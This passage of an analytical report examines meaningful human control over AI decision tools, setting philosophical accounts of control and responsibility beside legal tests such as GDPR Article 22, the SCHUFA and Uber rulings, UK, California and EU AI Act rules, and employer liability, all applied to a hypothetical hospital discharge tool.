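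Kiener's position also separates responsibility from control. The lorry driver is answerable for an accident he could not control, so the fact that a doctor must answer for a discharge does not show that the doctor controlled it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which Kiener co-wrote, suggests that the task is better described as closing a "control gap", by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, than as finding someone to blame. Closing that gap requires an account of control that doesn't depend on who gets the blame.

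### Guidance control

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of the kind of control people need to be responsible for everyday actions. They call it "guidance control", and it has two requirements.

The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently in a wide enough range of situations, and would act on it in at least some of them. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise that as a reason to go out, but be unable to act on it.

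The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. A brainwashed person does not meet this requirement, even if they reason well afterwards. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does meet it, because they chose to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result. A doctor who decides out of laziness to sign every file unread is in much the same position, though one whose employer allows one minute a file has a better excuse.

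A person can have guidance control without the power to change the result. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a neuroscientist who wants a person to make a certain choice and will interfere with the person's brain at any sign of a different one. The person makes the wanted choice unaided, so the neuroscientist never steps in. Many philosophers hold that the person is responsible, because the choice came from the person's own reasoning. Suppose, similarly, that a hospital manager would quietly reverse any refusal by a doctor to discharge a patient, but the doctor reads the file, finds good reasons for discharge and signs. The doctor has guidance control over the signature, although refusing would have changed nothing for the patient.

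### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend guidance control from a single mind to an arrangement of people, machines and rules. Writing mainly about weapons, they argue that a person "in the loop" may lack the information or options to influence what matters. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

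The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. The system must also track the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that cannot detect children, for example, cannot respond to a commander's wish to spare them.

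A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To discover this, someone has to change the background while keeping the animal the same.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

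The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here. The gap would close if the programmers explained the limits and the commanders understood them.

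Tracing also gives people duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot should find out before a flight whether the plane's collision-avoidance system will let the pilot do what is needed in an emergency. The pilot relies on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Similarly, a doctor who agrees to sign the tool's recommendations should first ask what information the tool lacks, and the hospital and developer should be able to answer.

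### Near and distant reasons

A single action can have many reasons. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), which is about cars that can switch between human and automatic driving, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons by their distance from the action. When a car steers right, the nearest reason may be the driver's intention to leave the motorway. More distant reasons include getting home, sleeping early and doing well at work the next day. Distant reasons are usually broader and further away in time, and they can belong to people other than the driver, as when society wants cars to obey traffic law.

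A system can respond perfectly to near reasons and still ignore distant ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that an automated car should follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. For example, Lucy wants to drive, so the car gives her the controls. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes the controls back, because her wish to drive now conflicts with safety. Lucy loses direct control, but the car does what she would want on reflection. Anticipatory oversight applies the same idea to AI agents by writing down a person's distant reasons before the agent starts work.

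The rule is risky in an approval chain. A doctor's wish to keep one patient in bed is a near reason, and the hospital's plan to balance its budget is a distant one. A system that always gave priority to the distant reason could overrule the doctor whenever keeping the patient cost money. The doctor also has distant reasons, such as a commitment to patients' safety, so someone still has to decide which distant reasons matter most.

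### Two versions of the hospital's tool

Suppose first that the tool responds to the hospital's wish to save money but not to the doctor's clinical reasons, and that the doctor signs whatever it recommends. The tool recommends discharging 800 of 1,000 patients when the hospital is short of money, but only 650 of the same patients when money is plentiful. Its recommendation for a patient stays the same even if a nurse records that the patient fell yesterday.

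This tool fails the tracking condition if the relevant reasons are the doctor's clinical ones, but passes if they are the manager's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the second kind of verdict in a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot follow the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what she wants. They say that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that she is clearly to blame. In their view, such control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not enough.

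Tracing is easier to judge. A manager satisfies it if she knows what the tool ignores and knows that families may hold her responsible. The tool is then under her control, not the doctor's, and there is no responsibility gap. This seems right, but it means that a rule requiring only that some human be in control would allow this tool, which should worry anyone who thinks that human control protects patients.

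Now suppose the tool responds to good reasons, but nobody understands it. It changes its recommendation when a patient has fallen, seems confused or has to climb stairs at home, as a good doctor would. The tool meets the tracking condition but seems to fail the tracing condition.

How serious this is depends on what "understand" means. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the framework leaves the term vague on purpose so that it can fit different uses. The condition mentions the system's capabilities and effects, not its internal calculations. So a senior doctor who has studied the tool's results, knows which patients it tends to misjudge and accepts responsibility for using it could meet the condition without being able to explain a single score. Similarly, doctors sometimes prescribe drugs knowing what they do but not exactly how they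 work.

If nobody knows even the tool's limits, tracing fails, and the claim that the tool tracks reasons becomes doubtful too, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. For example, the tool may have learned that patients whose notes mention a daughter do well at home, a pattern that holds only until the hospital starts to record every patient's relatives. Patients could benefit from such a tool for years, but nobody would be prepared for it to stop working.

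### Whose reasons count?

The verdict on the cost-saving tool depended on whose reasons are relevant. The tracking condition requires only that the reasons belong to humans, who may be users, designers or lawmakers. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the word "reasons" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

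Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because guidance control is about those. A drug addict's craving is a motive, but the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. On this reading, the cost-saving tool fails the tracking condition whatever its manager wants, because a patient's fall is a good reason for caution and the tool does not respond to it.

This solution creates another problem. According to utilitarianism and many related theories, good reasons are the same for everyone. If a patient is likely to fall at home, the doctor, the manager and the developer all have a reason to prevent the discharge. A tool that responds to that reason is responding to one that all three share, so we cannot use tracking to determine which of them is responsible.

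Veluwenkamp describes three ways supporters of the framework could respond. They could deny that good reasons are the same for everyone, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that purpose. Veluwenkamp finds the third option the most plausible.

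*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues for a limited version of the first option. It says that many of a person's reasons come from their roles, so a system that follows a supervisor's commitment to her students is following *her* reasons. This works well for an agent with one principal. But in the hospital, a doctor has duties to this patient and a bed manager has duties to everyone waiting for a bed, and their roles do not determine which of them should prevail. Veluwenkamp's third option fits an approval chain better, because it separates the question of whether the tool does what there is good reason to do from the question of who must answer for it.

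Kozlovski objects that a system that tracks only normative reasons may interfere too much. A gambling addict might tell a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. A patient who wants to go home against medical advice raises the same problem. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's right to make their own choices is itself a normative reason, but someone would still have to decide how much that right weighs against the patient's safety.

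### When good reasons allow more than one answer

Kozlovski's main criticism is that good reasons often do not determine what to do. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't.

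Kozlovski argues that ordering reasons by distance does not help, because giving each reason a value requires a common unit that may not exist. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could answer that their rule needs only an order, not exact values. But this order cannot rank two reasons that are about equally distant, such as a patient's safety and their wish to live at home.

The hospital example has so far assumed that every recommendation is right or wrong. Suppose instead that in 100 of the 1,000 cases, good doctors could reasonably choose either option. One tool recommends discharge in all 100 cases, and another recommends keeping all 100 patients in. Both respond to good reasons every time, so both satisfy the tracking condition. Whoever decides how the tool handles such cases controls the outcomes for those 100 patients, and a doctor who checks one file at a time will find nothing wrong.

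This also makes it harder for the doctor to answer for the result. Kozlovski gives the example of an AI system that recommends patient A over patient B for an organ when the reasons support either choice. If the doctor asks why, A's age is not a sufficient explanation, because other facts favour B. The doctor needs to know what trade-off the designers built into the system.

One remedy is for the tool to make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski warns that this could make the tool much less useful if the cases are common. In the hospital, 100 files at ten minutes each would take a doctor about 17 hours, which seems manageable. The doctor's judgment would also matter more in these cases, because the tool has no better answer to offer. But the remedy works only if the tool can recognise them.

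### Meaningful control and effective oversight

Meaningful human control is a property of a whole system, and anyone along the chain can help achieve it. By contrast, Sterz and colleagues set four conditions that one particular person must meet to be an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The two standards can therefore disagree about the same hospital.

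| Case | Tracking | Tracing | Is the signing doctor an effective overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good tool, a senior doctor who understands it and answers for it, and a signing doctor with one minute a file | Passes | Passes | No, the doctor lacks epistemic access |
| A cost-saving tool, and a manager who understands it and reverses every refusal | Passes only if the manager's reasons count | Passes | No, the doctor lacks causal power |
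| A tool that nobody understands, and a doctor who examines every patient and can refuse | Passes if the doctor corrects the tool's mistakes | Fails | Yes, for dangers the doctor can find by examining the patient |
| A tool that always sends home borderline patients who live alone, and a doctor who catches clear medical errors | Fails if fairness is a relevant reason | Passes if someone understands the pattern and answers for it | Yes for medical errors, no for unfairness |

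In the first case, the system meets the philosophical standard without help from the person who signs. The signature may be unnecessary, and the hospital should not present it as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues would excuse a signing doctor who had no time to find the error, but Kiener would still expect the doctor to explain to the family what happened.

The third case is the reverse. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge. A doctor who knows nothing about the tool can still tell that discharge is unsafe if the patient cannot stand up. That protects this patient, but nobody knows how the tool is affecting patients on other wards.

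An overseer can also meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. Suppose the doctor sees that a discharge is unsafe and could stop it, but signs because the ward needs the bed. The doctor fails as a safeguard and deserves blame for it. Sterz and colleagues warn that job design can cause such conflicts. In their example, a manager has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring system for unfairness, but can correct the unfairness only by inviting candidates who seem weaker.

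Well-meaning overseers can also lose motivation. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, 41 for each of two exercises, which left about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, and a chance to contribute something meaningful. An employer that provides none of these may find that its overseers stop trying.

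The conditions can also fail together. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less causal connection to the crash than participants with one. These feelings may differ from the control people really have. But tracing depends on someone recognising their own responsibility, and if a hospital leaves its doctors no real choice about what to sign, perhaps none of them will.

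## Legal tests of whether human involvement is real

Lawmakers have to turn ideas about control into rules that a regulator can apply to a particular hospital or bank. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, points out that under UK data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated" and is also a duty in its own right.

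The first role gives firms a reason to add a token human. Suppose a law entitles patients to an explanation and an appeal whenever a computer decides alone. A hospital could avoid both duties by having a doctor click "approve" on every file. In *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, the American employment law firm Littler tells employers they can remove a tool from the state's rules "entirely" by ensuring meaningful human involvement in their decisions. That is a good outcome if the involvement is real, so the law needs a way to check whether it is.

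New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software used in hiring. Critics told California's privacy regulator that businesses had avoided the law by adding minimal human involvement.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Health data has stricter limits. The organisation must also provide meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

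All this protection depends on the word "solely". *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word as a long-standing concern. If "solely" is read literally, a single human click would be enough to remove the protection.

The EU's data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a person who routinely applies a computer's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time, but a doctor with one minute per file could hardly do that.

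In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's fraud signals, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not made their qualifications and knowledge clear. Requiring the firm to prove that its review was real matters a great deal, because drivers cannot see what happens inside a review team. Under this approach, a signature alone would prove very little, and the invented hospital would need evidence of what its doctor did with each file.

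The same court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, which assigned drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile and used both in allocating rides. The court treated this as automated decision-making that Ola had to explain to its drivers.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), dealt with a similar question about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the weight of each factor a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

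The court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected people significantly because, as the German court had found, a poor one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played "a determining role" in lending, calculating it was itself an automated decision.

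The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An approval chain can create the same gap when the developer understands the tool but the doctor who signs off on its recommendation does not.

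The ruling also makes a token human less useful, since a bank employee who stamps each refusal does not change how closely the refusals follow the score. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal scholarship, notes that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not say how often others must follow a score before it counts as the decision. A high rate of agreement does not show whether a loan officer independently agrees with the score or follows it without checking, a limitation it shares with Douer and Meyer's causal share.

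A court's choice of rate also matters. Suppose the hospital's doctor signs 792 of the 800 "discharge" recommendations but changes 50 of the 200 "keep in" ones. The doctor agrees with the tool in 94% of cases overall, but 99% of the patients marked for discharge go home. The CJEU considered what happened to people with poor scores, so a patient who went home too early could argue that 99% is the relevant figure.

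### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

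The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
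- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May.

The draft's standard is demanding for individual cases, but it leaves out some of the people with the most control. A senior doctor who sets the tool's threshold and compares discharges with readmissions every month may prevent more errors than the doctor who signs. Under the draft, this work does not make any discharge count as less automated.

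The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone, if they tell people about them and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that this removes the old right for all decisions except those that use "special category" data, which includes health data. For most decisions, a firm therefore has less to gain from pretending that a human decided. But a hospital that relies on a doctor's token approval could be breaking the law, unless the patient has given explicit consent or the decision meets a legal test of substantial public interest.

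The standard is also flexible in two other parts of the Act. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person "to accept, reject or influence the decision", which would seem to be true even if nobody ever used that opportunity.

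Many employers appear to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many had described their tools as only supporting human decisions. Thirty employers is a small sample, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

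### California's three-part test

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Under the test for human involvement quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business generally has to notify people beforehand, let them opt out and explain the logic on request. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

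An earlier draft covered much more, including technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. *What Is ADMT?*, from the human resources association SHRM, explains that this meant any tool whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The draft rules would have covered a careful doctor who gave the tool's score a lot of weight, but the final rules do not. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA says it narrowed the definition to focus on higher-risk uses and make the rules simpler for businesses to apply. The draft was closer to SCHUFA, where the influence of the score mattered more than the presence of a person.

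Some commenters warned the CPPA about automation bias and asked it to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The CPPA replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that this was unnecessary, because analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". On that reading, a doctor who has one minute per file fails the test. But this explanation is in a table of replies to comments, and the regulation itself doesn't mention time. The CPPA also said that reviewers do not have to examine "all" information, which seems less strict than the EU guidelines.

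### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The tests described so far determine whether other duties apply. Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight itself a duty, so a hospital cannot avoid it by adding a doctor. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

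Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Awareness may not help much, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had all learned to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still made their diagnoses considerably worse. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law concentrates on developers and does too little about how design and working conditions cause the bias. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people use AI, and to hold both developers and deployers to account.

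Baum and Laux add that Article 14 requires a different kind of role from Article 22. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as demanding an approval gate, because without one the computer decides alone. Article 14 requires someone prepared and able to correct the system, and a person with a veto can meet that requirement.

None of this binds hospitals yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover, so it would probably apply to the hospital's tool.

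### What genuine oversight requires

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on what makes oversight work rather than a legal interpretation. It builds on the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues and shows how public bodies have failed to meet them.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.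 Both groups of staff had the formal authority that most of the legal tests require.

The EDPS recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding by itself, and oversee it accordingly. It also recommends:

- enough time for each review, depending on how much judgment the task needs;
- protection for reviewers who override the system;
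- training that includes real examples of the system's failures;
- outside audits of how often reviewers simply follow the system.

One such audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure does not show whether they were right to do so. Airport security uses a more informative method, in which software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and tells the screener whether they spotted them. A hospital could give its doctors the same feedback by planting wrong recommendations in their queue.

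Good conditions for review may not be enough if reviewers share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch unfair discharges would have to make clear to them that fairness matters even when beds are short.

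### The US test for clinical software

In the United States, whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device can depend on whether doctors can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from this regulation. To qualify, the software must give health professionals recommendations based on medical information, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also enable professionals to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them. Developers can sell exempt software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

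The FDA interpreted the exemption strictly in 2022. To qualify, software generally had to offer a range of options instead of a single answer, and the FDA warned that automation bias grows when people have to act urgently. It relaxed this position in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Professionals must still be able to review the basis for its recommendations, because the statute requires it.

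The change may matter less than it seems, because a list of options is not a reliable safeguard. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a ranked list than as a single diagnosis.

The exemption rests on a more doubtful assumption, that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation protects against a wrong one. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the software gave wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations. Sources that seemed to support a wrong answer similarly misled the dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues.

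The exemption makes more sense for simple tools. If software suggests a dose and links to the guideline it used, a doctor can open the guideline and check the number. Reviewing every such tool would be wasteful for the FDA. But if a score combines hundreds of items from a patient's record, a doctor can't tell from a description of the method whether this patient's score is wrong. Before these more complex tools qualify for the exemption, the FDA could require their developers to show that typical users catch planted errors.

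### Seven tests, one hospital

The hospital example has three versions. In the first, a doctor has one minute per file and signs all 1,000 recommendations without reading them. In the second, a trained doctor spends ten minutes on each file, examines the patient, and agrees with the tool 99% of the time. In the third, each recommendation takes effect after thirty minutes unless a trained doctor objects, and the doctor has time to read one file in five.

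The table treats every test as if it applied to the hospital. In practice, California's privacy law exempts most patient records.

| Test | Rushed doctor signs everything | Careful doctor nearly always agrees | Trained doctor has a veto | If the human role falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Not real | Real | Real only for the files read | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
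| Uber ruling | Not real | Real if the hospital can prove what the doctor did | Real only for the files read, with proof | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| SCHUFA ruling | The score is the decision | Unclear | The score is probably the decision | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | Not real | Real | Real only for the files read | Safeguards, and strict limits on health data |
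| California | Not real | Real | Real only for the files read | Notice, opt-out and explanation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Hospital probably in breach | Can comply | Can comply if the doctor reads the right files | Breach of the Act |
| US clinical software test | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Probably fails, because the tool acts by itself | Regulation as a medical device |

The rushed doctor fails every test except the American one, which concerns the software's intended use. A tool that clearly displays the reasons for its recommendations could be exempt from FDA review even if the hospital gives nobody time to read them. An opaque tool does not become exempt because a doctor uses it carefully.

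The careful doctor who nearly always agrees with the tool is a problem only under SCHUFA. This doctor might be the best safeguard of the three, but a court that looked only at outcomes would see them following the tool. The hospital could show that the agreement was independent by having the doctor record an opinion before seeing the recommendation.

The tests differ most on the veto. Under the data protection rules, the 800 unread recommendations are automated decisions, however good the doctor is. Under the AI Act, the arrangement could be acceptable if the system reliably directs the doctor to the riskiest files. If the fifth of files the doctor reads contains 45 of the 50 errors, and the doctor's reading catches 80% of them, the doctor stops 36. A doctor who has to open every file, but can read only 222 of them carefully, stops about nine. The veto makes patients safer as a group, but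 no person considers most of their cases.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, because they fail to spot errors and often override good advice. Green also argued that the policies give a false sense of protection, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and for vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for them.

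If Green is right, a law that requires a doctor's signature could be worse than no law. A hospital might reject the tool for being wrong in 5% of cases if it had to defend the tool on its own merits, but buy it if a doctor is supposed to catch the errors. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

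In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. They distinguish nine roles. A person may correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. A person may also stand in for human judgment as a symbol, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help others use the system.

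These roles have different requirements. A doctor who corrects errors needs time and independent information, while one who takes over when the tool breaks down needs regular practice without it. A doctor who protects a patient's dignity needs to talk to the patient, which may not reduce errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that a badly designed combination of person and machine can "foster the worst of both worlds" (quoted by the EDPS). They want lawmakers to state which role the person should play and regulate the whole system so that the person can perform it.

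This helps explain why the legal tests disagree about the veto. Article 22 is partly about dignity and the chance to contest a decision, so it matters that a person considers each case. Article 14 is about reducing risk, so what matters is how much harm the overseer prevents.

Defenders of oversight duties accept much of the evidence about human failure. In response, Laux (2023) proposes "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises. Democracies use term limits, courts and divided powers because they do not assume that officials are honest and competent. Laux would apply similar safeguards to overseers. Organisations would have to justify using a system and publish tests of how well their oversight works. Overseers would serve for limited periods, have narrow mandates and make decisions in groups. People harmed by a decision could go to court.

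Laux's and Green's proposals both require a justification and evidence. They differ mainly on whether weak oversight is a reason to redesign the oversight or to doubt that the system should be in use. The answer should depend on the system. If the hospital's tool makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, weak oversight is a problem worth fixing. If the tool is acceptable only because a doctor is supposed to catch its errors, the hospital should not use it until the hospital has shown that the doctor can catch them.

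Legal duties also give people something to enforce. Uber's drivers succeeded because the law required human involvement to be more than symbolic. Without that rule, they would have had less reason to find out what the review team did. This is a good reply to the claim that such rules only protect against blame, but it holds only if someone brings a case. The drivers knew they had lost their accounts, whereas a patient sent home too early may never learn that a tool recommended the discharge or that the doctor who signed it had one minute to decide.

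Green's demand for evidence is also practical. Airports already measure how many planted threats their screeners find, and a hospital could report how many planted errors its doctors catch. None of the seven tests explicitly requires this kind of measurement.

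## Legal doctrines that make liability follow control

Even if a court finds that a doctor's review was genuine, someone still has to decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Judges in private law, under which people claim compensation from one another, dealt with shared control long before AI. They have used several tests to identify the party in control in disputes over hired cranes, stolen cars and crowded operating theatres.

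Suppose a patient in the invented hospital falls on the ward. A nurse records the fall, but the tool doesn't read nurses' notes and recommends discharge. A doctor with one minute for each file signs the discharge. The patient goes home, falls again and breaks a hip. The developer decided what the tool reads, and the hospital decided how long the doctor had to review each file.

### Employers and the right to control

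An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing the job, but usually not for those of independent contractors. The traditional test for telling the two apart is control. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which defines someone as an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control" how they do the work.

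An employer's right to control the work counts even if the employer seldom or never uses it. If only actual supervision counted, an employer could avoid liability by not supervising anyone. A hospital therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it never told the doctor how to read a file.

In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), the Court of Appeal held a hospital liable after a patient admitted with two stiff fingers left with four stiff fingers. English judges had once thought that hospitals were not liable for their doctors' professional mistakes, because managers cannot tell a surgeon how to operate. Lord Justice Denning explained that a hospital is liable, whether or not it knows enough to direct its staff's work, because it chooses them and can dismiss them, which is close to control by setting terms.

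The test also applies when two firms share a worker. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to another firm, and the driver injured a man. The contract described the driver as the other firm's employee, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the other firm could tell the driver which cargo to lift but not how to work the crane.

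In the hospital example, the hospital is vicariously liable if the doctor was negligent. A court might find negligence because no careful doctor signs a discharge after one minute. But it might instead find that this doctor did as well as anyone could in the time. The patient would then have to show that the hospital was itself negligent in setting the workload. That claim fits the facts better, because the hospital, not the doctor, could have changed the workload. The tool's mistake does not create vicarious liability, since the law does not treat a program as an employee.

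### Mobley v. Workday

A company that supplies a program can be an agent, even though the program itself cannot be an employee. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, which sells personnel systems. He says every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

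In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the discrimination laws do not cover a software vendor. The laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

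Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty makes the decision itself, whereas Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

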